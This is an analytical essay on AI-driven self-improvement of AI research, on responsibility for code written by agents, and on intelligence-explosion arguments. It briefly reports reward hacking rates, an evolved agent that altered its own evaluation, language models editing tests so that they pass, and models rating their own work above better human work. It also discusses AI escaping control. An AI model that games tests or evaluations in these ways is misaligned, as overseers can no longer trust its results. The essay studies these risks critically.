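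An agent selected for high grades may have adapted only to the grading tasks, so Srikanth and colleagues tested it on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the selection tasks. It matched or beat Weco's own agent on all four, though an agent from the middle of the run did better on two of them. In a separate test, reward hacking fell from 55% of cases to 32%, compared with 39% for Weco's agent, although the grade did not measure reward hacking.

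These gains are real, but "self-improvement" overstates how they were made. In the main run, Weco's human-built agent did all the rewriting, using Claude Opus 4.7, while the agents it rewrote used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash.

Improvement can compound only if the improved agent is also a better improver, so Srikanth and colleagues tested for this in what they call an ignition test. They put an agent from the middle of the run in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, then did the same with Weco's agent. The final grades averaged 0.780 with the evolved agent and 0.782 with Weco's. The evolved agent seemed to reach that level in about half as many steps, but the researchers rightly called the comparison inconclusive, because three noisy runs per agent are too few to settle it and more would have been too expensive.

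One task's scoring script failed every test case if a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that fixed this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the broken evaluation rather than exploiting it. That is reassuring about this patch, but it also means that an agent under evaluation could alter how the evaluation ran, which recalls EURISKO. Some of the other additions seem to do nothing. For example, a rule meant to avoid choosing lucky high scorers never changed a choice in the outside tests.

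AI agents have also helped in a contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT to a set standard as fast as possible. METR (2026) found four records from late 2025 and early 2026 credited to an AI agent and a person. All four agents were purpose-built research systems, and METR called their contributions "relatively shallow".

### Claude as a researcher

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which a team of Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in alignment research. The problem is a small version of the one people will face if they have to supervise machines smarter than themselves.

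The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. As a hypothetical example, suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model gets 80% when trained on correct answers. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using only the weak supervisor would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered 23% in about a week. The agents, which proposed their own hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97%.

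The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing power. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The winning result also "didn't transfer cleanly" to full-scale models, which suggests that it was suited to the test setting. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, and $18,000 is not a lot to spend on a research result.

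Anthropic also gives each new Claude model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. As Anthropic acknowledges, the 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so it does not mean that Claude could make Anthropic's real training 52 times faster.

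Judgement is the hardest part of research to test. Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude where the researcher had gone off course, and asked various models for the next step. Another Claude, given the outcome of each session, compared their answers with the human's choice. Mythos Preview beat the human choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. This sample favoured the models because it included only moments where the human had chosen badly. At 127 other moments, where the human's choice was strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. A model at this level can be useful for catching mistakes without being ready to run the project.

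### What the companies' own records show

Companies have the best data on how much AI helps their research, but METR (2026) warned in July that reports of AI's contributions are biased towards successes and so are hard to generalise from.

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. This may be an underestimate, because Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code, and other software generated some of the remaining code. The figure measures how much of the code Claude writes, but people can still decide what to build and how to design it.

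Anthropic also reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code as before, but its essay first compares their output with 2021 to 2025 and later with 2024. Output had already begun to climb in 2025, so the two baselines should not give exactly the same multiple. Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

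A discussion of an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher whose conclusions some of his colleagues dispute, raised another reason for doubt. If engineers spend half their time coding, and each piece of code still needs the same amount of other work, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of code they produce. To produce eight times as much this way, they would have had to spend seven-eighths of their time coding beforehand. More likely, coding now takes so little effort that engineers write things they would once have skipped.

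Some of this extra code is valuable. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, but no person would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic did not save four years of labour.

Staff surveys are no more reliable. In March 2026, 130 Anthropic researchers gave a median estimate that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, and METR's randomised trial in early 2025 gives good reason to agree. Experienced programmers in that trial took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

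That trial is now badly out of date. METR (2026) reported in February that developers are probably faster with AI than they were a year earlier, but that its new data gave little indication of how much faster. It had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

OpenAI measures how much its agents are used rather than what they produce. By mid-August 2026, its research organisation was running 3.1 "agent-workdays" for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts this to 24.8 hours of agents running for each eight-hour human day. This measure counts all running time, whether or not the agent accomplishes anything. The top tenth of users each use more than $7,000 of agent output a day, but that figure measures cost, not value.

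Records of what the agents do are more informative. OpenAI sorted the agents' output by type of research work and found growth in every category between January and August, especially in technical help and monitoring experiments. High-level planning remained a very small share of the output. Most successful tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention, and this finding excludes failed tasks. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

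Several OpenAI teams have held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions. This evidence is modest but perhaps the most convincing, because nobody set out to produce it for an announcement.

### Amdahl's law

The limit that slow tasks place on a whole project can be calculated. If a share p of the work runs s times faster and the rest is unchanged, Amdahl's law gives:

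total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A 100-day research project might consist of 80 days of writing code and running experiments and 20 days of choosing what to try and judging the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments 50 times faster, they take 1.6 days. The remaining work still takes 20 days, so the whole project takes 21.6 days, which is about 4.6 times faster.

Once the AI is this fast, nearly all the remaining gains are in the work that people still do. Doubling the AI's speed again would only cut the project to 20.8 days, and even an infinitely fast AI could not get it below 20. Halving the time people spend on choosing and judging would instead cut it to 11.6 days, for a total speed-up of about 8.6 times.

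Anthropic's engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it, and its staff have far more ideas and projects than they can pursue. So the company now has Claude review every proposed change too. It estimates that such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

Computing power is the other obvious limit. An AI can write the code for a training experiment in a minute, but the experiment may occupy thousands of chips for a week.

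### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on how fast a whole company is progressing is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people to the assessment for eleven weeks. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

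METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 or 3 times. It based this estimate partly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score has grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

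Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. METR says the drop may have occurred because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

A company could also improve its models faster by buying more chips. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. The 80% estimate is the figure most directly relevant to self-improvement and the hardest for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR added that much of the redacted evidence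 had several plausible interpretations.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) counts it in METR's favour that its team had not expected to find much acceleration. Mowshowitz also writes that the internal data on Anthropic's unreleased models make it much harder to defend the view that there was a single jump, at Mythos, with normal progress before and after. Someone looking only at the released models could reach that view.

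Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger speed-up of researchers. She is at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts. Her argument is roughly as follows.

Models improve because companies use more computing power and find better algorithms. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms must contribute three units to double the total from two to four, so they have to improve three times as fast. Cotra's range is about 2 to 3 times.

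Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a simple model from economics in which, if the two matter equally, progress depends on the square root of labour. Tripling progress then requires nine times as much labour, and her range becomes 4 to 9 times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she estimates a speed-up of about 10 times today. She stresses that this is very uncertain, but notes that Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

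The agreement between 10 and 12 is weaker support than it looks, because programmers have estimated their own speed-up so badly. The calculation also assumes that fast researchers can partly make up for scarce computing power, for example by designing better experiments. By contrast, under Amdahl's law, if waiting for experiments took up half of the time and could not be shortened, infinitely fast researchers would only double the pace of discovery, and the threefold improvement in the example would be impossible. Either researchers can get much more out of each experiment than this suggests, or something else contributed to the acceleration.

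METR agreed in a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

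### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Benchmarks like those in Anthropic's index mostly have clear right answers, but a lot of research doesn't, so Epoch AI tried to automate its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which six models attempted 11 tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to find the relevant context and use tools, and Epoch graded them by the standards it applies to its staff. The two highest-scoring models averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

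Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the standard for an employee on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt, and had trouble picking out the important findings.

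They also preferred their own work to better work by people. This casts some doubt on Anthropic's report that Claude succeeds at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks, because a Claude model decided which sessions were successes.

Most of Epoch's tasks are not AI engineering, and a model that does graphic design poorly could still be excellent at building language models. But both kinds of work require planning a project and recognising what matters in the results. Epoch's findings fit OpenAI's observation that agents do very little high-level planning, and they help explain how Anthropic can progress twice as fast on well-specified tasks and still need its researchers.

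### Which kinds of self-programming exist

AI systems that write programs for other tasks are now ordinary tools, so showing that a coding agent can write a file sorter no longer requires an experiment.

Some systems also change their own programs as they run, within limits. AERA rewrote its models of conversation in 2013. Many current agents add to their own instructions, memory and skills while people use them, though the language model inside the agent usually stays the same. Methods for improving during use are the largest group in Chen and colleagues' survey and the most widely deployed.

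AI has engineered successors to harnesses but not to whole AI systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² produced better agents over many rounds without a person approving each change, though people had chosen the tasks, the scores and the fixed language models. The Darwin Gödel Machine gave some evidence that better agents are also better at producing the next ones, but the ignition test of AIDE² could not confirm this. For the models themselves, AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic and runs many of the experiments at OpenAI, so a large part of the real work at both companies is automated AI engineering. People still choose the research directions and decide which results to trust, and no company has announced a model that designed and trained its own successor without people.

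## Who is responsible for code that no person wrote

When a program causes harm, people usually ask who wrote it and whether that person was careless. AI now writes most of the new code at Anthropic, so code there often has no human author. Scientists were already arguing about who is responsible for such programs in 1960, when the best learning machines played checkers.

### Wiener and Samuel

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), an MIT mathematician, rejected the belief, common at the time, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Such a program learns its own weights for the features of a position, so in Wiener's view these machines "escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

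Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but argued that they might do so too late. This argument does not require a machine to have desires or to be cleverer than people. He compared the problem to ataxia, in which a patient has healthy muscles but cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. An off switch is useless to someone who doesn't know when to press it. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

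Wiener also worried about badly chosen purposes. A machine trained on war games might win on points while destroying the country it was supposed to defend. He wrote that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program could outplay him, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie", he wrote, in a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer specified. He thought anyone who disagreed had to believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion.

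Samuel's own program fits this description. He gave it the rules of checkers, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter, and it worked out the weight of each feature in 8 or 10 hours of play. He had not foreseen the weights, but he had built the program to find them.

Samuel and Wiener were mostly answering different questions. Samuel explained where a machine's purposes come from, while Wiener asked whether anyone could intervene in time. A programmer could be the source of all a machine's purposes and still be unable to stop it.

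Agents now write code faster than people can review it, which supports Wiener's premise about speed. Samuel's premise that programmers specify the rules is harder to defend. Some language models, when told to make the tests pass, have edited the tests, although nobody wrote a rule that led them to do so. Engineers wrote the training procedure, but that is very different from specifying the behaviour. An aim can also follow from a person's instructions even though she would have forbidden it.

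Samuel did not change his mind. Commenting on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries "an almost paranoid obsession" and objected to "flaying the computer for man's failings". He had a point about blame, because people can easily use the computer as an excuse. But Wiener had asked people to be more careful about what they switched on, and had not offered them that excuse.

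### Programs that nobody understands

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, thought that ordinary software already had this problem. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that many large programs had been written by many people over many years, and that nobody understood them any more. An organisation that relied on such a program was making decisions by criteria that no one could state. It also could not safely make substantial changes to the program, because they might break the whole system. Weizenbaum objected on moral grounds, since people who cannot explain a decision cannot justify it, and they can use the computer to avoid trying.

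AI-written code makes his objection stronger, because no person ever had a reason for some of its key decisions. The programmers who wrote an old program had reasons, and an investigator could sometimes find the programmers and ask. *Vibe Coding as a Reconfiguration of Intent Mediation in Software Development* (2025) warns that future maintainers will be unable to reconstruct the reasons for key decisions unless someone keeps a record that connects prompts, revisions and code.

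An invented case makes the positions easier to compare. A company trains a model to answer customers' questions for a chain of pharmacies, and an engineer asks a coding agent to make the training cheaper. The agent writes a 400-line change that, among other things, skips the longest conversations in the training data because they use the most computing power. A second agent reviews the change and recommends it, and the automated tests pass. The engineer has 60 changes to deal with that day and approves this one without opening it.

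Many of the skipped conversations were long because the pharmacist had asked what other medicines the customer was taking. The new model asks this less often. It recommends ibuprofen to a man who takes a blood thinner, and he suffers a serious bleed.

Nobody wanted a model that asks fewer questions. Wiener's account fits this case better than Samuel's, because the company could have understood the change in half an hour but understood it only after the man was in hospital. Samuel could trace the harm to the engineer's wish to save money, from which the agent derived the subsidiary aim of skipping long conversations. That fairly explains where the aim came from, but the engineer's request for cheaper training was innocent.

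### Matthias's responsibility gap

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she has enough control over it. She must know the relevant facts and be free to choose among alternatives.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it operates, so neither its maker nor its operator has enough control over what it becomes.
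3. There is therefore a growing class of machine actions for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thought that giving up such machines was unrealistic, because simple programs that people can fully check cannot do the same work.

Matthias began with ordinary objects. If a man burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The user learns what to expect from instructions, even unspoken ones, and this transfers control to him. Matthias then imagined an elevator that learns the traffic patterns of its building and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted what the elevator would learn in that building.

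Programmers lose control gradually as machines take over more of the programming. They can read and correct every line of a conventional program, but they can only test a neural network from outside. If the network keeps learning while in use, earlier tests may no longer apply. In genetic programming, which produces programs by random variation and selection, programmers do not write the program at all. Matthias wrote that the designer then "creates a machine that programs itself". A coding agent that changes how a model is trained reduces the programmer's control further.

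The argument is weakest on what kind of knowledge control requires. A drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, but he knows he is taking a serious risk, and people rightly blame him for it. Matthias dismissed statistical knowledge in a footnote, because knowing that 97% of elevators work well does not guarantee that a particular one will. But responsibility for a risk doesn't require a guarantee. In another footnote, he conceded that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning elevators without a proper warning. By the same reasoning, the pharmacy model's developer might be responsible for letting agents change the model's training while knowing that nobody was reading the changes.

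Matthias also discussed moral and legal responsibility mostly together, although compensation does not always require blame. In many legal systems, the keeper of a dangerous animal must pay for injuries it causes, however careful she was. A similar rule could make the company pay for the man's treatment even if no individual deserved blame. According to *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025), the law treats AI systems as tools and places responsibility on those who build, deploy or adjust them. A court would therefore have several possible defendants but might struggle to establish which of them caused the harm.

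The engineer is a harder case. Matthias would not blame a technician who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive. The engineer had more control than the technician, because she could have opened this particular change. But she could not have read all 60 carefully, and unlike the sandstorm, her workload was chosen by people at the company.

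### Designers of programs that rewrite themselves

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008) argued in *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* that an agent that changes its own programming cannot become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. They were replying to the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued that computers are, or may soon be, moral agents.

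Their argument depends on the difference between how a system looks to its owner and how it looks to its designer. Suppose a table of situations and responses controls the file sorter that began moving receipts to the "Tax" folder. The owner sees only what the sorter does, so it may seem to have made up its own mind. The designer can look at the table and find the entry that caused the move.

Grodzinsky and colleagues hold that an agent that cannot modify its table is not a moral agent, and that its designer bears full responsibility for its behaviour. They hold that the designer "retains strong moral responsibility" even for an agent that can modify the whole table, and that learns and has intentions in a technical sense that satisfies Floridi and Sanders.

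A good reason to agree is that letting a system rewrite itself is a design decision. AERA's designers, for example, kept it from changing how its motivations are managed. Designers who impose no such limit have also made a choice, and they can foresee that the system may change in ways they would not like. But "strong" responsibility is less than "full" responsibility, so other people, such as those who train or use the system, may also bear some.

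The pharmacy case has several designers. One company built the coding agent, and another set up the process that let the agent's work through without anyone reading it. The coding agent also designed part of the new model. Saying that the designer is responsible therefore doesn't settle how to divide responsibility between the two companies.

The designer's view also reveals less than it did for the sorter, because an engineer cannot look up "ask about other medicines" in the pharmacy model's weights. But she can still examine how the model was made, and she has more reason to do so because she cannot read the finished program. A simple count would have shown that the longest conversations were missing from the training data.

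### Is there really a gap?

The philosopher Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he disagreed both with pessimists who want to stop building systems that might create one and with optimists who want to bridge it. The philosopher John Danaher sets out Tigard's reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If investigators can trace the harm to people, those people are responsible. If they cannot, and the machine is not the kind of thing that anyone can sensibly blame, there is still no gap, because demanding a culprit was a mistake, as it would be after a lightning strike.

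The second half of this reasoning is less convincing when people have made the harm untraceable. A company decides whether to keep records and whether anyone reads its code, whereas nobody arranges for lightning to strike. If the pharmacy company cannot explain what went wrong because it kept no logs, the injured man can still reasonably demand an explanation.

Tigard's account in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* is more useful here. He describes holding people responsible as a way to express moral demands, understand one another and improve the future. People adjust how they do this when the other party cannot respond in the normal way. Somebody can change the coding agent's instructions, restore the missing conversations and explain to the patient what happened, without needing to resent the agent.

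*Find the Gap* agrees that people can be responsible without full knowledge or control, since they routinely hold one another responsible in such cases. But it criticises Tigard for not explaining what justifies these practices. It draws on the philosophers Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer to argue that they are justified because being answerable to others helps people become more responsible.

On this account, it makes sense to blame the engineer if blame would make her more careful. But when she has 60 changes a day to read, blame would more likely teach her to hide how little she reads. Blaming the manager who set her workload could get the workload changed.

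Danaher, however, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome, because they can spare people the burden of tragic choices, in which every option is in some way wrong. This argument might apply to a hospital with too few ventilators, but the company could not use it as a defence, because choosing cheaper training over safer medical advice is not a tragic choice.

In *Responsibility gaps and technology*, Oimann and Tollon argue that much of this debate repeats older disputes about how far responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment. The gap looks larger if responsibility depends heavily on them. The injured man may find no one who clearly deserves his resentment, but he can easily find people who owe him an explanation.

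Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) make these differences explicit by dividing the responsibility gap into four. All of them appear in the pharmacy case, and each needs a different remedy:

- **Culpability.** It may be unfair to blame any one person for the bleed. Giving a named person enough time and authority to check changes to medical data would make blame fairer next time.
- **Moral accountability.** The engineer cannot explain the change she approved, even to herself. She needs a short account of what it does, or fewer changes to approve.
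- **Public accountability.** Patients and regulators cannot find out why the model stopped asking about other medicines. Logs and a duty to disclose would help, even if nobody was to blame.
- **Active responsibility.** Nobody thought it was their job to ask which conversations the agent might remove. Training and clearly assigned duties could prevent that before anyone gets hurt.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci look for a general solution in "meaningful human control", an idea Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. It requires that a system respond to the relevant human reasons, and that at least one person involved in its design or use understand both the system and their own responsibility for it. The pharmacy company met neither requirement, because the agent's change responded to cost but not to safety, and nobody at the company understood the change. The approval button gave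 the engineer formal power to stop it, which is much less than meaningful control.

This four-part division is the most useful of the replies because it separates the question of blame from the question of explanation, and shows that solving one problem can leave the others unsolved. Compensation from an insurer would help the injured man, but no one would learn from it why the model had changed.

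### What contracts and approvals settle

In practice, software companies already answer some of these questions by making the customer responsible. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools. Providers typically give users any rights the providers have in the code and make users responsible for its correctness and legality. OpenAI's terms require users to evaluate output for accuracy, using human review where appropriate. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer paid.

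Treude thinks this arrangement makes sense for a tool that someone supervises closely, but less sense when an agent plans and carries out long series of changes. The contracts treat delegating work to an agent as ordinary tool use, so the pharmacy company would probably struggle to pass the cost of the accident on to the company that supplied its coding agent. The contract doesn't determine what either company owes the injured man, who did not sign it.

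An approval is also weak evidence that anyone checked the code. Farrag and Saber (2026), in *Where Accountability Lives*, studied 121 archived items, including documentation for four coding agents and the policies of seven providers. They found no record anywhere in this documentation that would show whether a user had done the checking that the contracts demand. GitHub's audit log, for instance, records that someone submitted a review, but not whether the reviewer approved the change. (Claims that something is missing are easy to get wrong. Other readers refuted five of the study's eight original claims of this kind.)

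The terms for Cursor, a coding tool, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions, but its documentation describes an agent that does the evaluation. The agent can record an approval for changes that fall below a risk threshold a person set in advance. If the pharmacy company used such a system, its records could show an approval even though no person had made a decision about that change.

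Farrag and Saber connect this to what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. The engineer in the pharmacy case is in that position. Her name is on the approval, so investigators will probably start with her and may be tempted to stop there.

She still bears some responsibility. If an approval means "I have read this" under the company's rules, she gave a false assurance that she could have refused to give. She deceived nobody if everyone at the company knows that an approval means "the tests passed", and most of the fault then lies with whoever allowed approvals to mean only that.

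### When code arrives faster than people can read it

Matthias doubted that human supervision could solve his problem. If every machine could have an expert watching over it, he wrote, nobody would need the machine. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he added that the speed, memory and senses of some machines make effective human supervision impossible. This objection applies only partly to code review, because a company can hold an agent's code for review before running it, though the delay costs money.

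Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, define a responsibility vacuum as a situation in which a decision is made but nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. When agents produce decisions that need approval much faster than a person can properly check them, approval becomes what they call ritual review, in which people keep signing but no longer understand what they sign.

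If a careful review takes 20 minutes and the engineer can review for six hours a day, she can review 18 changes a day (H). The agents produce 60 (G), so she would have six minutes for each if she tried to review them all. With three equally fast colleagues, the team could review 72 a day and the vacuum would disappear, but it would return if the agents produced 100.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding automated tests makes the problem worse. A green tick is quicker to read than 400 lines of code, so busy reviewers check the ticks and gradually stop reading the code. The second agent's recommendation could have the same effect. But tests catch bugs, and Anthropic's automated reviewer would have caught some that its engineers missed. More tests could therefore make a company's code safer even while its staff understand less of it, and safer code would have mattered more to the injured man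 than the staff's understanding. Romanchuk and Bondar do not deny that tests work, and their argument is conceptual and includes no measurements of real teams.

An experiment gives another reason to doubt that reading is enough. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that the automated checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, often while feeling very confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

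The missing pharmacy conversations were a silent defect too. If the engineer had opened the change, she might easily have taken it for a sensible way to save money and approved it. In that case, not reading it was still a fault, but it made no difference to the patient.

Human code review was never mainly a way to catch bugs. Farrag and Saber cite a study of 570 review comments at Microsoft in which only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements to the code. These figures don't measure the share of bugs that reviewers catch, but they suggest that companies expected too much from a reviewer's approval long before they had coding agents.

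Reading a random sample would not help much. If the engineer carefully read 18 of the 60 changes, she would have a 30% chance of opening the dangerous one. If she then had an even chance of noticing the problem, she would catch it 15% of the time. She would do better to spend her time on the changes most likely to hurt someone, if she could tell which ones they were.

In *(No) Separation of Concerns*, Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026) offer some practical ways to find them. They reviewed 33 philosophy papers on AI agents and drew lessons for software teams. They are particularly concerned about "ethical fading", in which people stop noticing that a decision has a moral side. For example, a choice about whose conversations to keep can look like a technical setting in a list of code changes.

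Cheong and colleagues suggest that teams decide which kinds of choice an agent must refer to a person, and that every change come with a list of the choices the agent made that the original task did not specify. The pharmacy agent would have had to list something like "skips the longest conversations", which takes a few seconds to read. A pharmacist who couldn't program might still have seen the danger at once. The list only works if the agent recognises that it has made a choice worth mentioning. Cheong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested their suggestions with software teams.

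They also recommend keeping changes small enough to read, and recording which agent produced each change and who approved it. A named person should own the tests, because an agent that can edit its own tests can make bad code pass. They warn against writing "the agent decided" in incident reports, because the phrase names nobody who can answer for the decision.

These measures help most while G is not far above H. When G is much higher, Romanchuk and Bondar think companies must either redesign how they make decisions or assign responsibility for whole batches or systems instead of individual changes. This seems right, and it also shows that the vacuum is only partial. Nobody understood the change to the training data, but a manager decided to let 60 changes a day go to an engineer who could read 18. The manager had the authority to make that decision and needed only simple arithmetic to understand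 it, so it is fairer to blame the manager than the engineer.

The company could make one person responsible for each release of the pharmacy model. She would not read every change, just as a newspaper's editor does not check every fact, but she would decide what evidence a release needs. She could have pharmacists question the new model about dangerous combinations of medicines and compare its answers with those of the old one. This is a much smaller task than reading 60 changes a day, and it would have had a good chance of catching the problem. She would also need the power to delay a release, because otherwise she could be blamed for a release she had no power to stop.

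This works only while people can judge the finished system. Pharmacists know what a good answer about ibuprofen looks like, but few people could say whether a new AI researcher has good judgement, and they might not find out for months. If agents also wrote the release tests and interpreted the results, the person in charge of the release, much like the engineer, would be approving work she had no practical way to check.

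## Whether it is right to pursue self-improvement that may escape control

A company can withdraw a bad release of a pharmacy model, but it might be unable to withdraw an AI system that had escaped its control and was building its own successors. People therefore need to decide beforehand whether such a system is worth building. I. J. Good, who made the classic argument that self-improvement would become a runaway process, believed that humanity needed a self-improving machine but that it might make humanity redundant.

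### Good's argument and its condition

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind.
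5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third, because each new machine might bring a smaller improvement than the last, as with the file sorters whose gains halved.

Good opened the paper with the bolder claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He gave little support for this. He cited an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes", because it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. But he added that "the sign is uncertain". If the machine might do as much harm as good, his estimate is a better reason for caution than for haste.

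In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) expected medicine to make giant strides every month. He also wanted there to be eventually only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, in case several came into conflict. As Gizmodo points out, people who quote his best-known paragraph usually leave out his condition that the machine be docile, which makes him sound more confident than he was.

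The condition is also hard to meet. People who don't know how to control the machine are supposed to ask it how, but they can trust its answer only if it is already docile. Someone has to establish that without relying on what the machine says. Companies that hope AI will solve alignment for them have the same problem.

### Chalmers's premises and Thorstad's doubts

The philosopher David Chalmers tried to make the argument more rigorous. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, divided it into three premises:

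- Within centuries there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.
- Within decades of that, there will be superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war would be a defeater, and so would a decision not to create them.

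The second premise depends on people creating AI by a method they can extend. Chalmers notes that human reproduction already creates human-level intelligence but isn't such a method, since better sex doesn't produce more intelligent children. Programmers, by contrast, can nearly always improve a program.

The third premise depends on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to the thesis, but replied that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects. His example was Turing, who was not very different from an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance.

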